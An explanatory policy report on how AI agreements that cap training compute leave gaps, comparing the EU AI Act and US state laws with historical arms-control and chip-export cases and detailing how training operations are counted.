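# How AI agreements limited to one kind of training or deployment leave risks uncovered

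## What an AI agreement covers and how risks fall outside it

AI agreements are treaties, laws, voluntary accords and public company commitments that restrict how people develop or use artificial intelligence. The accords and company commitments are usually not binding. Many agreements restrict only one activity, such as training runs above a certain size, public releases, or one military use. A developer can then comply fully while the danger that prompted the agreement grows through an activity it does not cover.

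Suppose several governments sign a treaty with one operative clause: "No party shall train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP." A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The clause sets an exact limit but leaves almost everything else open to interpretation.

Estimates of the computation used to train a model differ in which operations they count. A developer trains a large model in several stages, usually after trial runs that it discards, and sometimes on text that another model generated for the purpose. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, found no agreed standard for measuring the total computation used in training. Most estimates count only the final run of the first stage, but the EU's AI Act, a binding law, also has regulators count fine-tuning and the generation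 of synthetic data.

It is also unclear whose operations the agreement covers. The parties are governments, which seldom train large models themselves. Unless each government also promises to stop companies on its territory from training them, a private laboratory can continue. A company that rents chips in a country outside the treaty can argue even more easily that the treaty doesn't apply to it.

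On this wording, a laboratory that finished a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model the month before signature may still run it, sell access to it and publish it. Whether it may train the model a little further depends on whether the new operations are added to the old ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would forbid new training above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep using today's models. The AI Act, by contrast, also covers earlier models. According to the news site EUbusiness, providers whose general-purpose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

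### The life of a model

Each stage in a model's life is a point at which an agreement can apply.

| Stage | What happens | What an agreement can do at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer trains the model on a very large and varied body of data, which builds its general abilities | Cap the size of the run, or require notice or a permit before it starts |
| Post-training | The developer adapts the model through fine-tuning on chosen data or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs | Count these operations towards the cap, or treat a heavily modified model as a new one |
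| Testing | Staff or outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Require particular tests, and name the results that bar the next step |
| Internal deployment | The developer puts the model to work inside the company, for instance writing code or running experiments | Require a risk assessment first, or regular reports on internal use |
| Limited access | Selected customers or testers use the model | Specify who may have access and for what purpose |
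| Public release | Anyone may use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the model itself | Require a safety report beforehand, or order the developer to withdraw the model |
| Release of weights | The developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can copy, run or retrain it | Forbid or delay publication; an order to the developer cannot recall copies afterwards |

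Real projects are less orderly than this. Developers test throughout, retrain models that are already on sale, and may never publish the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) account for this by treating everything a provider does to a model, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider therefore cannot reset its compute count by calling each update a new model. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

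Internal deployment is the stage outsiders are most likely to overlook. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models in-house, which comply with any request. They may also give internal systems access that no outside customer gets, such as permission to read the company's private code or launch training runs. Internal deployment may have no definite start date, because staff can move gradually from testing a model to relying on it.

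Inference means running a trained model, whether for staff or for the public. A single inference takes far less computation than training. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Pistillo and colleagues cite about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 for one inference, so it takes a trillion inferences to match the training run. A widely used model can reach that number. Developers can also have a model reason for longer or make many attempts at each question, which uses more computation but gets better answers from the same weights.

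Choosing which stage to restrict involves a trade-off. A cap on pre-training prevents all uses of the models it blocks, including harmless ones, and the drafter has to set it without knowing what those models could have done. A rule on release can be based on test results, but by then the model exists, staff may have been using it for months, and a thief may have copied it. Scher and colleagues choose the earlier stage because once someone has trained a system that can cause catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which takes more invasive measures.

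### The parts of scope

The scope of an agreement has six parts: activity, trigger, parties, exemptions, place and duration. The activity is what the agreement restricts, such as training or release. The trigger is what brings a particular model, company or act into scope, such as a compute total, a release, a test result or a revenue figure. In the one-clause treaty, the activity is training and the trigger is passing 10^26 FLOP.

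The AI Act shows why a drafter should distinguish activity from trigger. A compute total of 10^25 FLOP brings a model under the Act's strictest duties. But under the code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance, a provider must submit detailed reports on a model when it places the model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. A reader who looked only at the compute figure would expect the same reports in both cases.

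The parties to an agreement are those it binds. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition of nearly all states, because they estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their proposal exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The AI Act instead exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read that exemption as too narrow to cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial model development, but this reading is untested.

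An agreement can define the place it covers as a territory or a type of site. New York's RAISE Act, a state law signed in December 2025, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would apply worldwide, and would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The treaty has no end date and would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. They list conditions that might justify lifting it, such as a years-long record of solved problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

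### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs in training a model, not the number it performs per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) give an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. An Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. They estimate that the computing time would cost about $70 million at what they call an optimistic 2024 rental price.

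Lawmakers use the number of computing operations used in training as a proxy for what a model can do. This proxy is convenient because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, since it has to reserve chips and money for a large run in advance. The European Commission relies on this when it tells providers to estimate their compute before pre-training begins and, if the estimate passes the legal threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks.

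The other reason is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These patterns are known as scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Compute is harder to game than a benchmark score because a developer who trains with less of it, using the same methods, generally gets a weaker model. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

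However, compute is only loosely correlated with risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks error, error tracks capability and capability tracks risk, with each link imprecise. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and that the results of that examination should mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs. The one-clause treaty relies far more on the threshold, since it forbids any run that passes it without further examination. Scher and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that nobody can yet predict the scale at which dangerous abilities will appear, so the limit has to be low and has to apply before training. This makes the ban broad, since their limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that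 people already run on their own hardware.

### Omission, substitution, ageing and breach

A gap is a risk that an agreement was meant to reduce but does not cover. A treaty against superintelligence does not have a gap just because it ignores biased hiring software, since its parties never set out to deal with bias. Conduct that creates a risk in a gap does not violate the agreement. Gaps arise in three ways.

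An omission exists from the first day because the text never covered the activity. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have evaluators look for scheming and loss of control, dangers that can arise while a company uses a model privately. But the bill's prohibition applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that the prohibition therefore does not cover a model that stays in-house. Careless definitions cause omissions like this one, and "deploy" could have been defined more broadly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that most of the legal texts it examined allow the word to be read as covering more than public release.

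In substitution, a gap grows because regulated parties move from the covered activity to an uncovered one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can, within limits, cut training compute by about 99% and keep the same capability. Under the one-clause treaty, a laboratory that wanted the abilities of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model could train one with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and use more inference compute each time someone ran it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe this as something developers might do, and do not document a company that did it to escape a rule.

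An agreement can also develop gaps as it ages, without anyone moving their work outside its terms, because its text stays fixed while the technology changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, abilities that took 10^26 FLOP when the treaty was signed would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later and about 1.2 × 10^24 after four, and the treaty would permit training at both levels. The decline is not always so steady. Another estimate they cite is that the transformer design behind current language models cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

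The same technique can lead to substitution or ageing, depending on why developers use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability is shifting from training to use, through heavier inference, software that lets models act with tools and memory, and compression onto consumer hardware, while existing compute thresholds do not cover inference. The thresholds are ageing if developers make this shift because it works better, but if they make it to stay under a threshold, that is substitution, and the threshold itself is pushing activity out of view. The EU's code of practice treats a rise in inference compute as grounds for reassessing a model, but only if the model is already in scope.

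A breach, by contrast, is conduct within an agreement's scope that violates it, whether or not anyone detects it. For example, a provider commits a breach if its model exceeds the AI Act's threshold and it fails to notify the European Commission, which can fine it.

Breaches and gaps need different remedies. More inspectors, better records and protection for whistleblowers all help against breaches, but they don't close gaps. An inspector who audited every chip in the laboratory that trained at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would correctly report that it had complied. Closing the gap requires changing the agreement's wording to add a new activity, lower the trigger, or include a catch-all clause that covers conduct by its purpose or effect. The AI Act addresses the two problems separately, with fines for providers who break the rules and a power for the Commission to adjust the compute threshold as technology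 changes.

Vague wording can make it impossible to tell which problem one has. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". An inspector with full access could find out exactly how much a company's staff used a model and still not know whether the company had broken the law.

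## Whether regulated parties move to what is left uncovered: the record

The claim that AI developers would respond to a compute limit by shifting to what it leaves uncovered is still a forecast. Navies, nuclear powers, carmakers and chip companies have been subject to narrow limits for longer, and their behaviour is easier to check.

### Cruisers after the Washington treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to prevent a naval arms race. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the treaty fixed the ratio of the five fleets in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. It also capped each new capital ship at 35,000 tons. Cruisers, a smaller type of warship, could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could build,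 according to the US Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

The negotiators knew about this omission. *Treaty Cruiser* recounts that at the same conference the United States proposed capping the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and other auxiliary warships, but the final treaty had no such cap.

According to the publisher's summary of *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books), the 1922 treaty in effect banned new battleships for a decade and navies shifted their emphasis to large cruisers, while designers tried to get the most power out of a ship within the limits. The United States eventually built 18 heavy cruisers and nine light ones under that treaty and its 1930 successor.

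That successor, the London Naval Treaty, closed the gap after eight years and one failed conference in Geneva. According to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, the treaty allowed Britain 15 heavy cruisers, the United States 18 and Japan 12. It limited light cruisers, which could carry guns of no more than 6.1 inches, by total tonnage instead: 192,200 tons for Britain, 143,500 for the United States and 100,450 for Japan. Each light cruiser could still displace up to 10,000 tons, so the American allowance was enough for 14 ships of the largest size.

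The United States used its whole allowance of 18 heavy cruisers, but some came after 1930, so the gap alone does not account for all of them. It is also unclear how many cruisers the navies would have built with no treaty.

### Nuclear tests after 1963

President Kennedy wanted to ban every nuclear test, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, it left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on the number of on-site inspections to check for them.

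The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then did all their testing underground. The yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* add up as follows for the three countries together:

| Period | Atmospheric and underwater tests | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1962 | 453 | 93 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| From 1964 | 0 | 1,199 |

The Soviet Union changed most sharply. It carried out 219 tests in the air or under water and two underground before the treaty, and 494 tests after it, all underground. The American figures are weaker evidence of substitution, because the United States had already started moving its tests underground. In 1962, the year before the treaty, 57 of its 96 tests were underground.

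Whether this was a gap depends on the treaty's purpose. If it was meant to reduce radioactive fallout, it largely worked. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* reports that worldwide exposure to fallout began to approach natural levels once testing moved underground. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, but the National Security Archive (2013) treats those leaks as possible breaches, since the treaty covered them. If the treaty was also meant to slow weapons development, the gap was very large. Most tests were used to develop weapons or study their effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and underground tests could do that too.

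The treaty also did not bind France and China, which did not sign it. By the Acronym Institute's figures, they carried out 69 atmospheric tests after 1963.

A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature 33 years later, in 1996. By then the United States, Russia and Britain had each gone at least four years without testing. As of October 2025 the treaty was still not in force, because nine of the states that must ratify it had not done so.

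### Warheads after SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which capped launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement froze land-based silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and limited submarine launch tubes to 710 and 950, respectively. It did not limit warheads or bombers, so either side could fit its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile carries and aims at separate targets.

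Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, estimated both sides' forces for each year. Adding their land-based and submarine figures gives these totals:

| | SALT I limit? | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | Yes | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| US warheads on those missiles | No | 4,028 | 7,232 |
| US bomber weapons | No | 3,573 | 3,568 |
| Soviet missile launchers | Yes | 2,050 | 2,391 |
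| Soviet warheads on those missiles | No | 2,005 | 6,003 |
| Soviet bomber weapons | No | 568 | 568 |

The Soviet warhead figures are uncertain, because Norris and colleagues assume each missile carried as many warheads as it could, but the pattern is clear. Launchers stayed within the limits while the warheads on them nearly doubled on the American side and tripled on the Soviet side.

Both superpowers had begun their programmes to add warheads before SALT I capped their launchers. The United States put its first MIRVed land-based missiles on alert in August 1970, and its land-based warheads increased by 200 a year in the two years before the agreement and by the same number in the year after. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to date the start of work on the three Soviet MIRVed missiles to 1969 and 1970. He traces the programme to an internal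 dispute over whether to keep vulnerable missiles or build ones that could survive an attack and retaliate. SALT I is therefore better evidence that an agreement can let a planned build-up continue than that a cap on launchers causes parties to add warheads instead. The cap may still have given both sides another reason to go through with their plans.

The bomber figures also suggest that parties do not always build more of what an agreement leaves uncovered. SALT I limited neither bombers nor warheads, yet neither side increased its bomber weapons in those seven years.

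The 1979 follow-on agreement, SALT II, limited MIRVs only moderately, in Podvig's words. The United States never ratified it but kept to parts of it for some years. In 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay under the ceiling on MIRVed missiles (Norris and Cochran, 1997, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*). Soviet missile warheads still reached about 9,600 by 1987, on slightly fewer launchers than in 1979.

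### How economists measure avoidance

Totals like these don't show which actions parties took because of a limit and which they would have taken anyway. Economists can sometimes tell the two apart when a rule sets a threshold on a scale and many products are spread along that scale. If companies adjust their products to get onto the better side of the threshold, there will be more products than expected just on that side and fewer just on the other. Economists call this excess bunching.

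To estimate the excess, a researcher divides the scale into narrow bins and counts the products in each. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the line and uses it to predict how many products would lie near the line without the rule. The excess is the actual count minus the prediction. Suppose the curve predicts 100 products in the bin just inside the line and 100 in the bin just outside, but the actual counts are 150 and 50. The researcher would infer that companies moved about 50 products from outside the line to inside. Comparing with years before the rule helps exclude other causes, such as a preference for round numbers.

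Sallee and Slemrod applied this idea to American cars in *Car Notches* (2012). The US "gas guzzler" tax on inefficient cars rises in steps, so a tiny improvement in fuel economy can save a buyer hundreds of dollars. Fuel economy labels also have steps, because regulators round to whole numbers, so a car that achieves 29.4 miles per gallon is labelled 29 and one that achieves 29.5 is labelled 30. For both the tax and the labels, Sallee and Slemrod found more cars than expected just on the favourable side of the steps, and concluded that carmakers were making small adjustments to get them there.

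Bunching is stronger evidence than the naval or nuclear cases provide, because the smooth curve approximates what would have happened without the rule. But it reveals only small moves near a threshold. It would not show a carmaker selling more light trucks, which the gas guzzler tax does not cover, or the Soviet move to underground testing.

### Chips made to fit the export rules

The best-documented case in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China through a binding rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it passed a threshold for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chipmaker could therefore avoid the rule by reducing either figure below its threshold.

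Nvidia made a version of its A100 chip with a lower data rate, the A800, which transferred 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Within about a month Chinese sellers were offering it, Euronews (2022) reported, citing Reuters. One Chinese server maker offered the A800 in a product it had earlier advertised with the A100. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". Nvidia also lowered the data rate of its next chip, the H100, for China. The Chinese version, the H800, had about half the H100's rate, according to a Reuters source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

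Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) reports that Intel also released a cut-down processor within months of the rule, and that AMD considered one. None of this breached the rule, because the chips were outside its scope.

The US government revised the rule in October 2023. According to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the revision dropped the data rate as a criterion and added a measure called performance density to "preempt future workarounds". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the data rate.

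Performance alone can now bring a chip within scope. It is measured as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 was essentially the same processor with a slower connection, so it came within scope once the data rate no longer mattered.

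Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It is there to stop a company from selling several small, efficient chips that together do the work of a banned one. Under the revised rule, the strictest controls apply to a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier, whose figures Export Compliance Daily sets out, covers weaker chips in two cases:

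- The TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and the density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
- The TPP is at least 1,600, and the density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

For some exports of chips in this tier, the seller can notify the government in advance instead of applying for an ordinary licence. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 falls outside both tiers only if it is larger than about 719 square millimetres, which makes it expensive for its performance.

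The revision closed the gap that Nvidia had used, but it also set new thresholds. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. The H20 kept very fast memory, which is valuable for running models but was not measured by the 2023 criteria. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the chip to China, and a few months later the government agreed to grant such licences.

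The chip case is clearer than the military ones because the timing is close, Nvidia described its aim, and the products differed mainly in the figure that the rule measured. The government took a year to respond, and a new export rule does not bring back chips that customers have already received. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), the revision also restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries, which was another way around the original controls.

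### Developers near the compute thresholds

There is no published evidence that an AI developer has kept a model's training compute below the threshold in the EU's AI Act (10^25 FLOP) or California's SB 53 (10^26 FLOP) to avoid legal duties.

Many developers have trained models above the lower threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. However, most of the AI Act's duties for such models began to apply only that August, so the count mainly reflects decisions that developers made before they had much reason to stay below the threshold.

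A bunching study of AI models would be hard to do. Sallee and Slemrod had official ratings for a large number of cars, but only a few dozen models are near the compute thresholds, and most leading developers no longer publish their compute totals. Outsiders have to estimate these from clues such as chip numbers and training time. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, a model listed at 2 × 10^25 might have used only 7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. Regulators will also have incomplete data, because developers need not notify the European Commission of models that stay under the threshold.

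Even a clear fall in training compute would not prove that a developer was avoiding a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the fall without reference to any threshold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that extra post-training, particularly training a model to reason, improved results at lower cost than a larger pre-training run, and it could get a better product sooner by applying that post-training to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again in later models.

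An investigator who suspected avoidance would therefore need evidence other than the total, such as internal planning documents that mention the threshold, or a cluster of models just under it that appeared only after the law took effect.

### From warships and chips to AI models

These cases overrepresent agreements whose gaps were exploited. Historians and arms control experts write about the Washington treaty and SALT I partly because the uncovered weapons multiplied, and a gap that nobody used attracts less attention. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and New START, whose drafters provided for new substances or weapons, would give a different impression. The cases here can show that substitution happens and how quickly, but not how likely it is. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list narrow agreements before knowing how they turned out, then count those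 whose gaps were exploited.

These cases suggest that parties are likely to move to an uncovered option when it gives them most of what they want with modest drawbacks. An underground explosion still tests a warhead, and the A800 was still a powerful AI chip. American and Soviet planners evidently did not see more bombers as an equally good substitute for more missile launchers when launchers were capped.

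Developers also have less reason to avoid the AI Act's threshold than they would have to avoid a ban. A developer that crosses the Act's threshold has to carry out evaluations and write reports but can still sell its model, whereas one that crossed the limit in a treaty like the one-clause example would have no lawful model. If companies turn out not to avoid the European threshold, that will be weak evidence of how they would behave under a ban.

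Inference is an imperfect substitute for training, because the developer pays the extra cost every time someone uses the model. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, that could cost more than the developer saved on training. Substituting inference looks more worthwhile for a few valuable tasks, such as research inside the company, where uses are few. If developers start to avoid compute limits this way, they may therefore do so first in internal deployment.

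## Writing a limit on training compute: what counts and how fast it ages

Two agreements with the same limit of 10^26 operations can cover different models, because a model's total depends on which operations each agreement counts. The table compares four laws with two earlier American measures, one revoked and one vetoed.

| Measure | Status | Training compute above | Counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning? | Covers distillation? | Counts synthetic data? | Counts inference by users? |
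|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Yes | Not named | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Yes | Not named | Not named | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In effect from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Yes | No, clause removed in 2026 | Not named | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Yes | Not named | Not named | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Unclear | Not named | Not named | No |
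| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26, if the compute also cost over $100 million | Fine-tuning only, and only if the model was already over the limit | Possibly, if the original model was over the limit | Not named | No |

New York has the most explicit wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same formula before final passage, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted law in the same terms. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright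 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California also counts later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The European wording is looser. The AI Act's operative article refers only to the "cumulative" computation used for training. What this includes is described in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. The recital covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts, but a provider could still argue that training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not enhance its capabilities, and leave that computation out of its total.

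The laws also differ in what the threshold does. In the EU, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler point out that a provider can try to rebut the presumption, and that the Commission can classify a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The three state laws use compute alone to decide whether a model is a "frontier model", with the cut-off at 10^26 operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue also exceeds a set level.

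A compute limit needs a carefully defined unit. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the American texts count "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler recommend the word "operations", so that a model stays in scope if developers change the arithmetic they use. The text should also make clear that the limit applies to the total number of operations. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the European measure as a cumulative number of operations "per second", but operations per second measure speed.

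### Adding up the operations

The European Commission's guidelines set out two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how many operations per second they achieved. The architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token (a word or part of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 27 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

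Suppose the laboratory that trained this model then uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model's training now totals 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether it has passed a limit of 10^26 FLOP depends on which training the rule counts.

| Counting rule | Total | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training plus all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in California, New York and Illinois | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
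| Fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over the limit, as in SB 1047 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Post-training only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

A drafter who includes reinforcement learning also has to decide whether to count the computing used to generate the model's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Making the attempts is technically inference. If a treaty counted only "operations used to adjust the model's parameters", and two-thirds of the laboratory's reinforcement learning compute went on making attempts, the total would be 9 × 10^25, under the limit again. New York's phrase, "computing for" reinforcement learning, more naturally includes the attempts.

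Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, and that regulators could not remeasure a model each time someone adapted it. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14%.

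Those figures are from 2024, and the argument from size has weakened since, because developers now sometimes expand post-training instead of pre-training, as the GPT-5 example shows. A rule that excluded post-training would miss the kind of training that developers have been moving toward for commercial reasons. Remeasurement is still a valid concern, but New York addresses much of it by counting only modifications that "the developer" makes, which excludes changes by the many outsiders who adapt a published model.

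Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one round or several. The threshold is meant to separate ordinary adaptation from fine-tuning that amounts to retraining. They note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, far too many for a regulator to follow.

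The 15% comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest that is clearly more than chance. In the Chinchilla data, error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% fall therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

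This is a weak basis for a legal rule, because the data come from pre-training, and fine-tuning can have larger effects for the same compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. The rule would also let a laboratory pre-train a model with exactly 10^26 FLOP, add 14% in fine-tuning, and stay within a limit that it would exceed under the state laws' formula. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the rule for the now-revoked executive order, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold. Copying New York's formula would be simpler for a drafter starting today.

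### When another company modifies the model

A counting rule must also cover models that pass between companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this threshold never applies to the original provider, whose own updates all belong to the same model. The threshold is only an indication. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission judges this case by case.

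A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original took. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fixed thresholds for this case: one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. For other models, its duties cover only the modification.

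In the example above, 3 × 10^25 is 37.5% of 8 × 10^25, so a second company that did the reinforcement learning would generally become a provider. But because the rule uses a fraction, the amount of training it exempts grows with the original model. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, another company could add 3 × 10^26 and stay under one-third, although that is 30 times the compute that brings a new model under the strictest duties. Several successive companies could also each add 30% and stay under the limit. A drafter could close both gaps by also setting a fixed ceiling on added compute and counting successive modifications together.

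The American texts are less clear about who is responsible. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company used 10^26 itself, so each could argue that it isn't a frontier developer.

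An earlier draft from the Illinois General Assembly addressed part of this problem. One clause released the original developer from responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated people, and made those people responsible if they met the definition themselves. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, deleted that clause, and the later bill text has no replacement.

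### Distilled and enlarged models

Distillation lets a developer transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one by training the smaller model on the larger one's output. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal news site, New York's original law applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that an amendment removed the distillation provision. The governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A lawyer might still argue that a student model falls under "other material modifications" to an earlier model, but a student is normally a separate model, and the legislature's deletion of a clause that named distillation makes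 the argument harder.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to cover distillation. One is to cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student took. The other is to lower the threshold by the compute that distillation saves, which they put at up to about ten times. Take a distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train:

- Without the allowance, a limit of 10^26 does not cover it.
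- With the tenfold allowance, the limit for a distilled model becomes 10^25, and the model is covered.
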